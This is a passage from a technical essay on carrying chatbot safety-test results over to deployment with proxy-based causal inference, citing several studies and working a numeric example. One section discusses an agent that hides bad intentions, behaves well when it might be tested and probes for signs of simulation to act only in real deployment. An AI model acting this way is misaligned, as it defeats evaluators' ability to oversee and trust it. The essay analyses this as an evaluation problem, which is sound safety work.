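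The evaluator finds q from the flag, by requiring the weighted test to contain the right number of flagged chats:

E_P[q(Z) | W] = Q(W) / P(W).

Scaled to 10,000 chats, this means

1,100 × q(1) + 1,500 × q(0) = 4,400, and

2,300 × q(1) + 5,100 × q(0) = 5,600,

which gives 6.5 and −1.83 again. To derive this equation, we need Z and W to be unrelated in the test among users in the same state, and the flag to fire at the same rates in both settings.

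Ordinary reweighting on the flag also raises the flagged share of the weighted test to 44%, so the difference between the methods is easy to miss. It does so partly by giving false alarms more weight. Weights based on Z cannot single out false alarms, because poor sleep is unrelated to them once we account for distress. These weights can raise the flagged share to 44% only by raising the share of distressed users to 40%.

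### Combining the two, and the cost in precision

Su and colleagues combine the bridges in a single estimate:

E_Q[h(W)] + E_P[q(Z) × (Y − h(W))].

This estimator is doubly robust, meaning it is correct if either h or q is correct. Suppose the evaluator mistakenly uses the raw harm rates of flagged and unflagged chats, 5.1% and 2.3%, in place of h. The first term is then 3.5%, the same as the estimate from ordinary reweighting. With the correct q, the second term adds the missing 2.5 points, bringing the total to 6%. If h is correct but the evaluator wrongly sets q to 1 for everyone, the first term is 6% and the second is zero.

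This protects against mistakes in fitting the bridges, which is a real concern when there are many variables and the analyst has to choose a functional form. It does not protect against bad proxies. If h and q solve the equations given Z and given W, then

E_Q[h(W)] = E_P[q(Z)h(W)] = E_P[q(Z)Y],

so the two routes agree whether or not the proxy conditions hold. An evaluator who gets 6% both ways has not confirmed that poor sleep is unrelated to harm.

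The identity also means that h and q don't have to be unique. Su and colleagues prove that any solutions to the two observable equations give the correct answer, as long as both equations have a solution and at least one of the two equations given U has one too. Bridges may not exist if the proxies are uninformative. But Su and colleagues argue that you may not need many proxies even when the hidden variable is complex. Social conditions, for example, have many dimensions, but perhaps only a few, such as job stability, have much effect on how well a treatment works.

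Using proxies makes the estimate much less precise. By the usual formula, the weights 6.5 and −1.83 reduce the effective sample size to about 6% of the test, so 1,000 chats would count as about 60. Weights on distress itself would keep 50%. The formula ignores the outcome, so it exaggerates the difference between the two methods, but the loss is still severe. The large-sample variance that Su and colleagues derive gives a standard error of about 2.6 points for 1,000 test chats, even with plenty of deployment data. The 95% interval would run from about 1% to 11%, which is too wide to show whether the system meets a 5% limit. Narrowing it to plus or minus one point would take about 25,000 test chats, compared with about 6,800 if distress were recorded.

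### A covariate or another test suite in place of the second sign

A developer may not have a variable like the sleep answer. Tsai and colleagues show that other things can take its place. They want the best prediction of Y for each value of X in deployment. A release decision needs only the overall rate, which is the average of those predictions over deployment.

In one of their settings, X itself is the second source of information about U. This requires a "concept" C, a measured variable through which X affects the outcome. In an example they take from earlier work, X is a knee X-ray, C is a set of clinical features visible in it, and Y is the severity of the disease. For the chatbot, X could be the user's message, C the kind of advice in the reply, and Y harm. Among equally distressed users who get the same kind of advice, harm must not depend on the wording of the message. Among equally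 distressed users, the proxy W must also be unrelated to both the message and the reply. This rules out a flag based on scanning the message, so W would have to come from elsewhere, such as the account history.

The bridge now depends on both the proxy and the concept. The evaluator fits it in the test by solving

E_P[Y | c, x] = Σ h(w, c) P(w | c, x),

where the sum runs over the values of w. Different messages come from different mixtures of distressed and ordinary users, and this variation does the work that Z did above. Tsai and colleagues prove that a bridge from the test is also valid in deployment, because its average given U is the same as that of a bridge fitted there. The prediction is

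E_Q[Y | x] = Σ h(w, c) Q(w, c | x),

with the sum over both w and c. Their proof assumes completeness, overlap and the existence of the bridges, but places no restriction on the form of U, which can be continuous. The deployment records have to include X, C and W. For an unreleased model, the developer could obtain C only by running the model on recorded messages.

Their other setting uses several test populations instead of C. Suppose the evaluator has a second test suite in which 20% of users are distressed instead of 10%, though nobody knows these percentages. The evaluator sees that the flag fires for 26% of chats in the original suite and 32% in the new one, and that the harm rates are 3% and 4%. The harm rate therefore rises by one percentage point for every six-point rise in the flag rate. The flag rate in deployment is 44%, which is 12 points higher than in the second suite, so the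 harm rate there should be two points higher, or 6%.

Pooling the two suites would discard this information, since the calculation depends on the difference between their results. *Regression-Based Proximal Reconciliation of Conflicting Trials with Unmeasured Effect Modifiers* (2026) concerns the analogous problem in medicine. The calculation requires that the suites differ only in their mix of users. If the second suite also has harsher graders, the slope of the line is wrong, and extending the line to deployment triples the error in that suite's harm rate.

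For discrete variables, Tsai and colleagues show that there must be at least as many test populations, and at least as many proxy categories, as hidden groups, and that certain matrices must have full rank. With three levels of distress, the evaluator would need at least three suites and a flag with at least three levels. If distress is continuous, no finite number of suites is enough in general. They construct a case in which the error of a bridge is a cosine wave that averages to zero in every available population. The bridge fits all the test data perfectly but fails in the next population, where the wave doesn't average to zero. Tsai and colleagues expect the error to shrink as the number of populations grows if the relationships are smooth enough, but they leave the rate to future work.

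Iglesias-Alonso and colleagues also use several populations, but they want to know what would happen under an intervention. Suppose the chatbot has a companion mode that distressed users choose more often. The harm rate among people who chose the mode reflects both the mode and the kind of person who chooses it. A developer about to switch everyone to companion mode needs the rate that would result from the switch, written Q(y | do(x)), where x is the mode. The formula is

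Q(y | do(x)) = P(y | E, x) P(W | E, x)^† Q(W),

where E labels the test populations and † is a generalized matrix inverse. In words, the analyst finds the combination of test populations that reproduces the distribution of the proxy in deployment, then applies the same combination to their outcomes.

With the two suites above (and only one mode, so that x can be ignored), the combination is −2 times the original suite plus 3 times the new one. It gives the correct flag rate, −2 × 26% + 3 × 32% = 44%, and harm rate, −2 × 3% + 3 × 4% = 6%. Only the proxy has to be measured in deployment. The matrix P(W | E, x) must have rank at least equal to the number of hidden groups, and Iglesias-Alonso and colleagues show with a counterexample that the data generally cannot determine the answer otherwise. Two suites with the same share of distressed users would violate the rank condition, however large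 they were.

All of these methods use W as a proxy for U and rely on a second source of variation that changes the mix of hidden groups, which reveals how W relates to Y. This source can be another proxy, a covariate or a set of test populations. An evaluator with only one flag and one test population has one equation with two unknowns, which has no unique solution.

### Recovering the hidden groups themselves

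Bridge functions give the overall rate of harm but not the rate among distressed users. Other methods first reconstruct the hidden groups. *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies* (Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues, 2022) does this with X, C, W and Y from the test and only X from deployment.

A simplified version of their calculation works on the table of 10,000 chats. Let A be the matrix of the shares of chats in the four cells, and B the matrix of the shares that are in each cell and end in harm, with rows for poor sleep and columns for the flag:

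A = [0.11, 0.23; 0.15, 0.51] and B = [0.0078, 0.0060; 0.0054, 0.0108].

Each hidden group contributes the same term to B as to A, multiplied by the group's harm rate, so the eigenvalues of A⁻¹B are the harm rates of the hidden groups. Here they are 12% and 2%, although nobody recorded distress. The eigenvectors give the rate at which the flag fires in each group. The last step is to find the mix of groups in deployment. If the flag fires for 80% of one group and 20% of the other, an overall rate of 44% in deployment means that the first group makes up 40% of users. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues use the distribution of X for this step, so they do not need W in deployment.

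The calculation cannot identify which group is distressed, but the overall rate doesn't depend on the labels. The group rates may be more useful to a safety team than the overall rate, since a hidden group with a 12% harm rate is a problem even if the average is under the limit. As the mix of users changes, the developer can also update the estimate from new deployment data without refitting the test model.

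These benefits require stronger assumptions. The hidden variable must be discrete, and, as Tsai and colleagues point out, the analyst must know how many groups there are. The groups must have different outcome rates, because otherwise the eigenvalues coincide and the groups cannot be separated. W also must not affect the outcome directly, so a flag that triggers a helpline message would be unsuitable. Tsai and colleagues' method avoids these restrictions but requires W in deployment.

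The method in *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders* (Prashant, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) does not require a concept variable. Besides X and Y, it requires either one discrete proxy or several test populations, only one of which must have known outcomes. Its key assumption is that for every hidden group, some value of X makes the probability of membership in that group at least η, where η is greater than one half. For example, a chat in which the user describes a breakdown in detail might identify a distressed user with near certainty. The proxy's distribution in such chats then shows its distribution among distressed users in general.

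The error in the recovered group probabilities is at most of the order of

(1 − η) / (2η − 1).

This expression is about 0.06 for η = 0.95 and 0.5 for η = 0.75, and it grows without limit as η approaches one half. Prashant and colleagues argue that η approaches 1 when X has many features and each provides new information about the hidden group. Full conversations have many features, so the argument may apply to them. It does not apply when evaluators record only topic, language and length, as they often do, because chats that agree on all three can come from either group.

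### What each method has to observe

The methods differ most in what they need from deployment, where a developer usually has the fewest measurements.

| Method | Test | Deployment | Second source of variation | Hidden variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Su and colleagues | W, Z, Y | W | Second proxy | Any, if bridges exist |
| Tsai and colleagues, with a concept | X, C, W, Y | X, C, W | Covariate X | Any, if bridges exist |
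| Tsai and colleagues, several populations | X, W, Y in each | X, W | Test populations | Discrete for full identification |
| Iglesias-Alonso and colleagues | X, W, Y in each | W | Test populations | Discrete |
| Alabdulmohsin and colleagues | X, C, W, Y | X | Covariate X | Discrete, known number of groups |
| Prashant and colleagues, with a proxy | X, W, Y | X | Covariate X | Discrete, nearly identifiable from X |
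| Prashant and colleagues, several populations | X in each, Y in one | X | Test populations | Discrete, nearly identifiable from X |

Iglesias-Alonso and colleagues use X for the treatment whose effect they want to know, while the others use it for a set of measured features. Su and colleagues can also adjust for measured features if these are recorded in both settings.

Su and colleagues' method is the most natural choice for the running example because it needs only one number from deployment, the flag rate, and the evaluator can collect Z from test participants under controlled conditions. Finding a good pair of proxies is difficult, though. Su and colleagues note that the routine safety measurements in medical trials usually don't affect the outcome, but tend to make poor proxies because they hardly vary between populations after adjustment for baseline variables. They suggest looking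 for better proxies by linking trial participants to health registries. For a chatbot, the equivalent might be linking test participants, with their consent, to their past use of the service.

### Why a difference needs fewer proxies than an absolute rate

Su and colleagues developed their main result for a difference between two treatments. Medical statisticians call a comparison anchored if it goes through a treatment common to both settings, such as a placebo. Without a common treatment, the comparison is unanchored, and the analyst has to carry over an absolute average. A chatbot developer's current model can serve as the anchor if it runs in both the test and deployment.

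To estimate the difference in harm rates in the test, the evaluator randomly assigns each chat to the new or the old model. If the two assignments are equally likely, the evaluator scores a harm by the new model as +2, a harm by the old model as −2, and everything else as 0. The average score estimates the difference. The bridge has to reproduce only this difference within each hidden group, which can be much simpler than reproducing each model's harm rate.

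With version A of the old model from the earlier comparison, the new model is two points safer for both distressed and ordinary users. The bridge is a constant, −0.02, and no proxy is necessary. With version B, the new model is one point safer for ordinary users and three points more harmful for distressed ones. The bridge for the difference is h(1) = 0.043 and h(0) = −0.023, so in deployment the new model is more harmful by

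0.44 × 0.043 − 0.56 × 0.023 = 0.6 points.

Adding this to the old model's observed rate of 5.4% gives 6%, the correct answer. The raw difference from the test had given 4.8%.

When distress is the only hidden driver, the same flag is also enough to estimate an absolute harm rate. The difference between the models becomes easier to estimate than the absolute rate when there is a second hidden driver. Suppose that users who live alone have a harm rate three points higher with either model and are also more common in deployment. The four hidden groups then have absolute harm rates of 2%, 5%, 12% and 15%, which a function of one yes-or-no flag for distress cannot reproduce. To estimate the absolute rate, the evaluator needs a richer set of proxies that also reflects living alone. In the difference, the three points cancel, so the distress flag is still enough as long as living alone does not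 change how often it fires.

Estimating a difference between models also places weaker conditions on Z. Estimating an absolute rate requires poor sleep to be unrelated to harm among users in the same state of distress, which is doubtful because tired people may make worse decisions. For a difference, poor sleep can affect the harm rate as long as it raises it equally for both models. A developer who has a current model in service and can measure its harms therefore has good reason to estimate the difference first and add it to the current model's known rate.

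Su and colleagues applied the anchored method to two trials of weight-loss drugs in people with type 2 diabetes. One compared liraglutide with a placebo, and the other, five to six years later, compared semaglutide with a placebo. They wanted to estimate how liraglutide would have performed among the patients in the semaglutide trial, but were concerned that social conditions, which neither trial recorded, had changed between the trials. They used three measures of blood sugar and insulin for W, and cholesterol and triglyceride levels for Z. With the standard adjustment, they estimated that these patients would have lost 3.62 kg more on liraglutide than on the placebo. With the proxies, the estimate fell to 3.18 kg, which raised semaglutide's estimated advantage over liraglutide from 3.43 to 3.86 kg. The 95% intervals for the two methods overlap widely, and 44% of the placebo patients in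 the liraglutide trial had no usable weight measurement at the end of the study period. According to Su and colleagues, no trial had directly compared the two drugs' effects on weight in obese people with type 2 diabetes, so they could not check either estimate against a direct result.

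## Where the proxy assumptions fail

The calculation with the distress flag and the sleep question reduces to a rule. The estimated harm rate in deployment is the 3% rate in the test plus one percentage point for every six points by which the flag rate in deployment exceeds the 26% in the test. With a deployment flag rate of 44%, this gives the correct 6%. The rule is exact if the proxy assumptions hold. If one of them fails, the rule still produces an estimate, which is often plausible.

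### A flag that changes between settings

The rule requires the flag to fire for 80% of distressed users and 20% of ordinary ones in both settings. Suppose that in deployment it catches only 60% of distressed users, perhaps because test participants described their feelings at length and the app's users are terser. It then fires for 0.40 × 60% + 0.60 × 20% = 36% of deployment chats, ten points above the test rate, which gives an estimate of 4.7%. The developer releases the system based on this estimate, but the true rate is still 6%, which exceeds the limit. The estimate falls below 5% whenever the flag catches fewer than 65% of distressed users.

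The flag can also become too sensitive. If it fires for 30% of ordinary users in deployment, the overall flag rate is 50% and the estimate is 7%. The two changes can also cancel out. A flag that catches 65% of distressed users and fires for 30% of ordinary ones has an overall rate of 44%, the same as if nothing had changed. The overall flag rate therefore cannot show whether the flag still works as it did in the test.

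The obvious reply is to measure the flag's accuracy again, on chats with an earlier model, by interviewing users or reviewing their accounts. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives a correction for a detector with known error rates. He has in mind a detector that reads a model's internal states, but the algebra is the same for a flag:

share of distressed users = (flag rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate).

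With the new figures, this is (36% − 20%) / (60% − 20%) = 40%. The evaluator can still recover the harm rates of 12% and 2% from the test, and the estimate is again 6%.

This remedy takes a lot of work, because someone has to establish which users really were distressed. It may also make the flag redundant. If the developer can do this for 500 randomly chosen deployment chats, the sample alone gives the share of distressed users to within about 2.2 percentage points (one standard error), which changes the harm estimate by only 0.2 points. The flag is then mainly useful for tracking the share from week to week, or when the users who agree to an interview are not a random sample.

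Rechecking the flag does not correct for a change in the harm rates. If distressed users in deployment have no counselor on call and their harm rate is 15% instead of 12%, the true overall harm rate in deployment is 7.2%. The flags are unaffected, so the estimate stays at 6%.

### A flag that barely separates the groups

A flag that fires for 55% of distressed users and 45% of ordinary ones is still a valid proxy. It fires for 46% of test chats and 49% of deployment chats, so a three-point difference in flag rate corresponds to a three-point difference in harm. A one-point error in the deployment flag rate therefore moves the estimate by one point, compared with 0.17 points for the original flag.

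A weak flag makes every other problem worse. The original flag's detection rate had to fall by 15 points to bring the estimate down to the 5% limit, but the weak flag's has to fall by only 2.5 points.

Sampling error grows too. Srivastava shows that the variance of the estimated share is at most 1/(4mγ²), where m is the number of deployment chats and γ is the detection rate minus the false alarm rate. Here γ falls from 0.6 to 0.1, so the developer needs 36 times as many chats to guarantee the same precision.

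That calculation assumes that the evaluator knows how often the flag fires for each group. An evaluator who doesn't know this has to estimate the conversion from flags to harm by comparing poor sleepers with everyone else. With the weak flag, the two groups' flag rates differ by only 1.6 points (47.1% and 45.5%), and in a test of 10,000 chats the standard error of that difference is about 1.1 points. If the observed difference is one standard error too small, the estimated deployment rate is 11.8%. If it is one standard error too large, the estimate is 4.8%.

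Weak proxies can be detected in the test data. If poor sleepers and others have nearly the same flag rate, at least one of the two proxies is weak, although the comparison does not show which. *GMM with Many Weak Moment Conditions and Nuisance Parameters* (2025) develops an estimator that combines many weak treatment proxies, used as Z, but it still relies on a separate outcome proxy, used as W.

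An evaluator could try to strengthen W by combining flags. If their mistakes were unrelated, a majority vote among about 70 flags with rates of 55% and 45% would be as accurate as the original flag. But flags based on the same message tend to make the same mistakes, so all 70 may miss a distressed user who writes tersely.

### Groups that look the same to the proxy

So far there have been two groups of users. Suppose that deployment also brings in a third, absent from the test. These might be people with eating disorders who ask about diets in a calm, practical tone. The flag fires for 20% of them, the same as for ordinary users, but 30% of their chats end in harm. If deployment traffic is 50% ordinary users, 40% distressed users and 10% from the third group, the flag rate is

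0.50 × 20% + 0.40 × 80% + 0.10 × 20% = 44%.

The estimate is therefore still 6%. The true rate is

0.50 × 2% + 0.40 × 12% + 0.10 × 30% = 8.8%.

Completeness rules out this situation by requiring the proxies to reflect every relevant difference between users. In *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies*, Rahiminasab, Soumi and colleagues (2026) ask how much of this requirement is necessary. They define a latent equivalence class as a set of hidden values that give the proxy the same distribution. In one of their examples, an expert inspects drones from several manufacturers and gives the same grade to manufacturers whose quality the expert cannot tell apart, so those manufacturers form one class. In the running example, ordinary users and the third group form one class and distressed users form another.

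Their central condition concerns the mix of classes, and it requires several test populations. Write the share of each class in each population as a matrix, with a row for each population and a column for each class. The cross-domain rank condition says that the rank of this matrix must equal the number of classes. (If there are measured variables X, this must hold for almost every value of X.) For the two test suites in the earlier example, with 10% and 20% distressed users, the matrix is

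[0.9, 0.1; 0.8, 0.2],

which has rank 2, as required. The mix in deployment is then a combination of the mixes in the suites, with the same multipliers of −2 and 3 as before. Many different bridges may fit the test data, but all of them must give the same prediction for deployment, because that prediction is the same combination of results they already match.

This improves on completeness. Suppose distressed users are either grieving or panicking, with harm rates of 8% and 16%, and the flag cannot distinguish between them. Tsai and colleagues' version of the full condition for discrete groups would require three suites and a flag with three levels. But if the two kinds of user are equally common in every population, they can be treated as one group with a harm rate of 12%, and two suites and a yes-or-no flag are enough.

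The method still assumes that differences within a class do not affect the outcome. If three quarters of the distressed users in deployment are panicking, the harm rate for that class is 14% instead of 12%. The true deployment rate is then 6.8%, but the method still estimates 6%. The third group causes the same problem on a larger scale. Rahiminasab and colleagues list this among their failure cases, noting that no valid bridge exists when the variation that affects the outcome falls inside a single class. The rank condition guarantees only that the bridges agree, and their shared prediction is generally wrong if the average harm rate of a class changes.

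Two suites cannot reveal such a change, since some pair of class harm rates will always fit two overall rates. A third suite provides a check. Suppose it contains 60% ordinary users, 30% distressed users and 10% from the third group. Its flag rate is 38%, so the rule predicts a harm rate of 5%, but the evaluator observes 7.8%. The prediction is clearly wrong, but a stricter grader or a flag that works differently in that suite could also explain the gap.

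Rahiminasab and colleagues propose two diagnostics. The first measures how many distinct proxy distributions the populations show, which indicates whether the populations are diverse enough, but it cannot count groups within a class. The second checks whether a more informative proxy or more diverse populations increase that number without improving predictions in the target population, which would suggest that the proxy misses something relevant to the outcome. Before release, however, a developer has no deployment outcomes to check predictions against. Their estimation method also uses a few target cases with known outcomes, so a developer could not apply it unchanged.

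Two further failures are easier to see. If the proxy carries no information about U, the method puts everyone in one class and cannot adjust for U. If the test populations are too similar, the rank condition fails, and the data are consistent with a range of deployment rates rather than just one.

#### When distress is a matter of degree

People are more or less distressed, and the cosine example from Tsai and colleagues shows how a continuous hidden variable can defeat any finite number of test suites. Let u run around a circle from −π to π, and let population r have the density

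(1 + cos(ru)) / 2π.

Suppose the evaluator has k test populations, numbered 1 to k, and the bridge's error at u is cos((k + 1)u). The error averages to zero over each of these populations, because the product of two cosines with different frequencies averages to zero over the circle. In population k + 1, the frequencies match and the average error is 1/2. If the error ranges from minus four to plus four percentage points of harm, the estimate for that population is off by two points.

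The example becomes less plausible as the number of suites grows. With ten suites, the error would have to go through 11 full cycles over the range of distress, and harm seems unlikely to rise and fall that often. But with only two or three suites, a slow wave is enough to cause the same problem, so the evaluator must also defend the assumption that no such wave exists.

### A proxy with an effect of its own

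The following table shows what happens when poor sleep, the reweighting proxy, directly affects harm or the flag by the same amount for distressed and ordinary users.

| Direct effect of poor sleep | Estimated deployment rate | True deployment rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Adds one point to the harm rate | 8.2% | 6.5% |
| Subtracts one point from the harm rate | 3.8% | 5.5% |
| Adds ten points to the flag rate | 4.6% | 6.0% |

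The second row could describe tired people who make worse decisions. The third could describe people who read advice late at night and wait until morning to act, and the fourth could describe users who say they are tired, which sets off the flag. In the last two cases, the system would pass a limit it should fail.

Such a small effect causes such a large error because distress accounts for only a 1.6-point difference in harm between poor sleepers and others, so an additional point increases that difference by more than half. The evaluator attributes the whole difference to distress, then extrapolates from a gap of about ten points in the flag rate within the test to a gap of 18 points between the test and deployment.

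Cobzaru, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *Bias Formulas for Violations of Proximal Identification Assumptions*, derive formulas for this kind of error when all the relationships are linear. They describe some of the key assumptions as untestable and offer the formulas as a first step toward sensitivity analysis. *Relative Bias Under Imperfect Identification in Observational Causal Inference* (2025) compares proxies with instrumental variables, which influence who receives a treatment but have no other connection to the outcome. Unlike an instrument, a proxy can be related to the hidden variable, but the outcome proxy has to meet two additional conditions.

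Using a bad proxy can give a worse estimate than using no proxy. In one simulation from *Semiparametric proximal causal inference* (2020), Z influenced W more strongly than the hidden variable did. The true treatment effect was 0.5. In the first of four scenarios, the doubly robust proxy estimate had a bias of 0.21, compared with 0.10 for a standard adjustment that ignored the hidden variable. The proxy estimate was worse in two of the four scenarios and better in the other two.

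Yu, Shi and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2025), in *Fortified Proximal Causal Inference with Many Invalid Proxies*, found something similar in 1,000 simulated studies of 3,000 cases each, with a true effect of 2. When they used an invalid proxy as if it were valid, the bias was 0.26, compared with 0.16 for an adjustment that ignored the hidden variable. The 95% intervals from the invalid proxy contained the true effect only 45% of the time. (The standard adjustment's intervals were much narrower and never contained it.)

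#### Using several candidates when some are invalid

An analyst often has several candidates for Z and suspects that some are invalid, but doesn't know which. Yu and colleagues also give a method for this case, which requires only that at least γ of the K candidates are valid. The analyst chooses γ, and the valid candidates need not be a majority. (This γ is unrelated to the flag's accuracy above.)

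As an example with two candidates, suppose the evaluator also asks about recent job loss, which 60% of distressed users and 20% of ordinary ones report. Distressed users then make up 44% of those who report both poor sleep and job loss, 11% of those who report only poor sleep, 13% of those who report only job loss, and 2% of those who report neither. Adding the first and last figures and subtracting the middle two gives 22 percentage points.

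The same calculation gives 2.2 points with harm rates and 13.3 points with flag rates, a ratio of one to six, as in the original rule. Now suppose that poor sleep itself adds one point of harm. The calculation adds that point for those who report both and subtracts it for those who report only poor sleep, so it cancels. The estimate is 6.3%, against a true rate of 6.5%. The error arises because poor sleep is more common in deployment than in the test, and the calculation leaves out the harm from that increase.

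The evaluator doesn't have to know which candidate is valid, but can then use only the joint pattern of the two signs, which takes more data to estimate. The method also needs a stronger form of completeness, and the direct effect cancels fully only if it is additive. If poor sleep adds more harm for users who have lost their jobs, part of the direct effect remains.

Yu and colleagues used the method to estimate how right heart catheterization affected 30-day survival in 5,735 hospital patients. They had eight candidate proxies from blood tests. As they raised the assumed number of valid proxies from two to eight, their main estimate stayed between 1.2 and 1.4 days of survival lost. A conventional proxy method, which assumed that two particular blood tests were valid proxies, gave 1.7 days. Yu and colleagues recommend varying the assumed number as a sensitivity check, because the estimate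 should not change as long as the assumption is true.

The check does not cover W, because the method always assumes that the outcome proxies are valid. Yu and colleagues consider those easier to find. For example, researchers have used hospital stays before the flu season to detect hidden differences between vaccinated and unvaccinated people, because a vaccine cannot prevent flu when none is circulating. A chatbot developer could similarly use a user's record from before the new model existed. The method also estimates treatment effects from outcomes under both treatments, whereas an evaluator carrying a rate over to deployment has outcomes in only one of the two settings, and so has less information.

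### Kinds of cases the test leaves out

The third group caused an error partly because the flag could not detect it. A better flag would have revealed that a new group had arrived, but the evaluator still would not have known its harm rate because the test included no such users.

Srivastava puts a lower limit on the error in such situations. Suppose a hidden kind of case makes up a share ε of the test and a larger share δ of deployment. Let L be the difference between its harm rate and that of other cases. The evaluator draws m test cases at random and sees only the model's outputs. Then for any method of estimating the deployment rate, there is a model for which the expected error is at least

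(δL / 4) × (1 − ε)^m.

The proof compares a safe model with a dangerous one that behaves identically except in the hidden cases. A test of m cases contains none of them with probability (1 − ε)^m, and such a test cannot distinguish the two models. If both models are equally likely, any guess between them is then wrong at least half the time. Their deployment rates differ by δL, so an estimate on the wrong side of the midpoint is off by at least δL/2. The average error when the test contains no hidden cases is therefore at least δL/4.

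For the third group, δ is 10% and L is 28 points. If the test includes no such users, ε is zero and the bound is 0.7 points, however large the test. This bound is cautious, because without further knowledge an evaluator could do no better than split the difference between the two models, which would give an error of 1.4 points in either case. If the group makes up 0.1% of the test, the bound is 0.63 points for 100 chats, 0.26 points for 1,000 and 0.03 points for 3,000.

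The error can be large even when the bound is small. Srivastava calculates that if a group makes up 0.1% of cases, an evaluator needs 2,996 random cases for a 95% chance of seeing even one from that group. The evaluator could learn almost nothing about a 30% harm rate from one chat, and would need about 40,000 chats to expect 12 harms from this group, as many as the original 1,000-chat test has from distressed users.

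Srivastava's bounds describe the worst case, and he says they do not imply that ordinary trained models behave like the dangerous one in the proof. The evaluator in his setting also knows nothing about deployment and cannot assume that similar inputs have similar outcomes. For an evaluator who chooses each prompt based on earlier responses, he proves a smaller worst-case bound of (εL / 4) × (1 − mε).

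The problem can also arise without an adversarial model. Srivastava's examples are a chatbot tested with few users who use abusive language, and a self-driving car tested mostly in good weather whose owner lives somewhere snowy. Testers can fix both problems by deliberately including more of the underrepresented cases instead of sampling at random. A developer who knows about the third group can recruit 100 of its members, then weight their results down to match the group's share of deployment. This approach fails only for groups that nobody has thought of or that the test cannot include.

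### Dangerous situations that a test cannot safely include

The omission may be unavoidable when the evaluator is testing an AI agent that nobody yet trusts. The evaluator has to limit the damage the agent could do, for instance by giving it fake accounts and no access to outside systems. But the agent needs real accounts and some power to change things to be useful in deployment. So situations in which a dangerous act would succeed occur in deployment but not in a safe test. If U is whether such an act would succeed, the test's design makes overlap fail. This change from test to deployment is sometimes called the safe-to-dangerous shift.

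The shift matters most if the agent is deliberately hiding bad intentions. It could behave well whenever it might be in a test, and wait to act on those intentions until it found one situation that no test could contain. It would therefore not need to tell tests from deployment reliably.

As argued earlier, a model responds only to its input, so it will respond the same way to a real bank account and a fake one that looks exactly like it. Overlap therefore has to hold only for inputs, which evaluators can make more realistic by starting from recorded deployment conversations and simulating tool responses. This brings tests closer to deployment, but the recordings come from an earlier model, and developers may give the new one tasks and permissions that the earlier one never had. An agent may also probe its surroundings until it finds evidence of a simulation. Even the date can distinguish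 deployment from testing if no test covers dates a year ahead.

Another reply is that today's systems have limited abilities. If evaluators could show that a model cannot tell tests from deployment, they could rely on its test behavior. But validating a measure of this ability requires data from real deployment. An evaluator might build a mock test and a mock deployment and check whether the model can tell them apart, but both are safe, and a capable model could correctly classify both as tests. Failure would be informative if the model were trying and the mock pair were easier to distinguish than the real pair, but establishing the latter requires already knowing how hard the real pair is to distinguish. Human experts could attempt the task instead, which would give some idea of what a system of roughly human ability could detect, but it would not rule out clues that people overlook.

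Training may rarely produce such a careful strategy. A model might instead acquire crude habits that also show up in tests. The shift would then be much less harmful in practice, but the test results cannot establish that training works this way.

Danger is usually a matter of degree, so a developer can give an agent limited permissions first, observe it, and then extend them. Each step then resembles the last more closely than full deployment resembles a sandbox. Human review of every consequential action can limit the damage in the meantime, though it is expensive. But an agent that has been running for months has evidence of being deployed that it did not have on its first day, so good behavior early on does not establish that it will behave well later.

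### Candidate proxies for language models

The table below applies these failure cases to four signals that a chatbot developer could plausibly record. The assessments are the author's analysis, not results from published tests of these signals as proxies.

| Candidate proxy | Assumption most likely to fail | Why | Can the developer test for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier flag for distress, as W | The flag fires at the same rates in both settings | Deployment users write differently from test participants, or someone retrains the classifier | Yes, with a sample of deployment chats in which the users' state is known |
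| Account history, as Z | The history is unrelated to harm among users in the same state | Experienced users may have learned when to distrust the advice | Not directly. Comparing several candidate signs can reveal a conflict, but not which sign is at fault |
| Language, as Z | The language is unrelated to harm among users in the same state | The model may give worse advice in some languages | Partly. Translating the same prompts shows whether the advice differs, but not whether readers use it differently |
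| Conversation length, as W | Length has the same distribution in both settings among users in the same state | The app's design and the new model's style both affect length | Partly. Randomly assigning users to two designs isolates the effect of the design, but the new model's effect on live users is unknown before release |

Some of these signals are more useful in another role. Language is better treated as a measured variable X, because it is recorded in both settings and X can affect harm directly. Account history may work better as W, which can also affect harm directly, provided that test participants have histories comparable to those of real users. If the test uses scripted prompts with no real users, there are no account histories, and chat length depends on the script.

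## Bounds when no proxy can be trusted

If none of these signals is a credible proxy, the evaluator can report a range instead of a single estimate. The methods so far aim for point identification, meaning the data and assumptions together imply exactly one deployment rate. A sensitivity analysis instead assumes a limit on how strong the unmeasured driver could be and calculates the highest and lowest deployment rates possible under that limit. If even the highest rate is acceptable, the developer does not need to know what the driver is.

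### The simplest bound

The deployment rate is E_P[w*Y], where w* is the ideal weight, based on everything relevant. We can rewrite this as

Q(Y = 1) = P(Y = 1) × E_P[w* | Y = 1],

the test rate multiplied by the average ideal weight of the chats that ended in harm. If every ideal weight lies between 1/Λ and Λ, so does this average. A test rate of 3% then allows a deployment rate from 1.5% to 6% with Λ = 2, and from 0.75% to 12% with Λ = 4. The upper end reaches the 5% release limit at Λ = 1.67, so the test result supports a release only if the developer can argue that no relevant kind of chat will be more than 1.67 times as common in deployment.

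In the running example, distressed users are four times as common in deployment, so the assumption holds only if Λ is at least 4. The resulting range includes the true rate of 6%, but also rates far below and far above the limit. The range is this wide because it covers the case where all 30 harms in the 1,000 test chats come from the group that is more common in deployment. Actually, 18 of them come from ordinary users, whose weight is two thirds, and the average weight of the 30 is only 2.

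If the evaluator has already weighted on measured variables, the same reasoning applies to the ratio of the ideal weight to the weight used. *Sensitivity Analysis when Generalizing Causal Effects from Multiple Studies* (Nie, Imbens and Wager, 2021) uses this ratio as its sensitivity parameter. No finite Λ covers a failure of overlap, because a group that the test left out would need an infinite weight.

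### Why rare harms make the bounds wide

Another kind of bound comes from the earlier formula for the error left after reweighting, which multiplies the correlation between harm and the missing part of the weight by their two standard deviations. Weighting on topic gives every chat in the example the same weight, so all the variation in the ideal weights is missing, and its standard deviation is 1. The standard deviation of harm is 0.171. Therefore

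0.18 × 0.171 × 1 = 0.03,

and a correlation of only 0.18 doubles the harm rate from 3% to 6%. A correlation of 0.12 is enough to reach the limit. An analyst who knew the standard deviation of the weights but nothing about the correlation would have to report a range from 0% to 20%.

For a test rate p, the error as a proportion of p is

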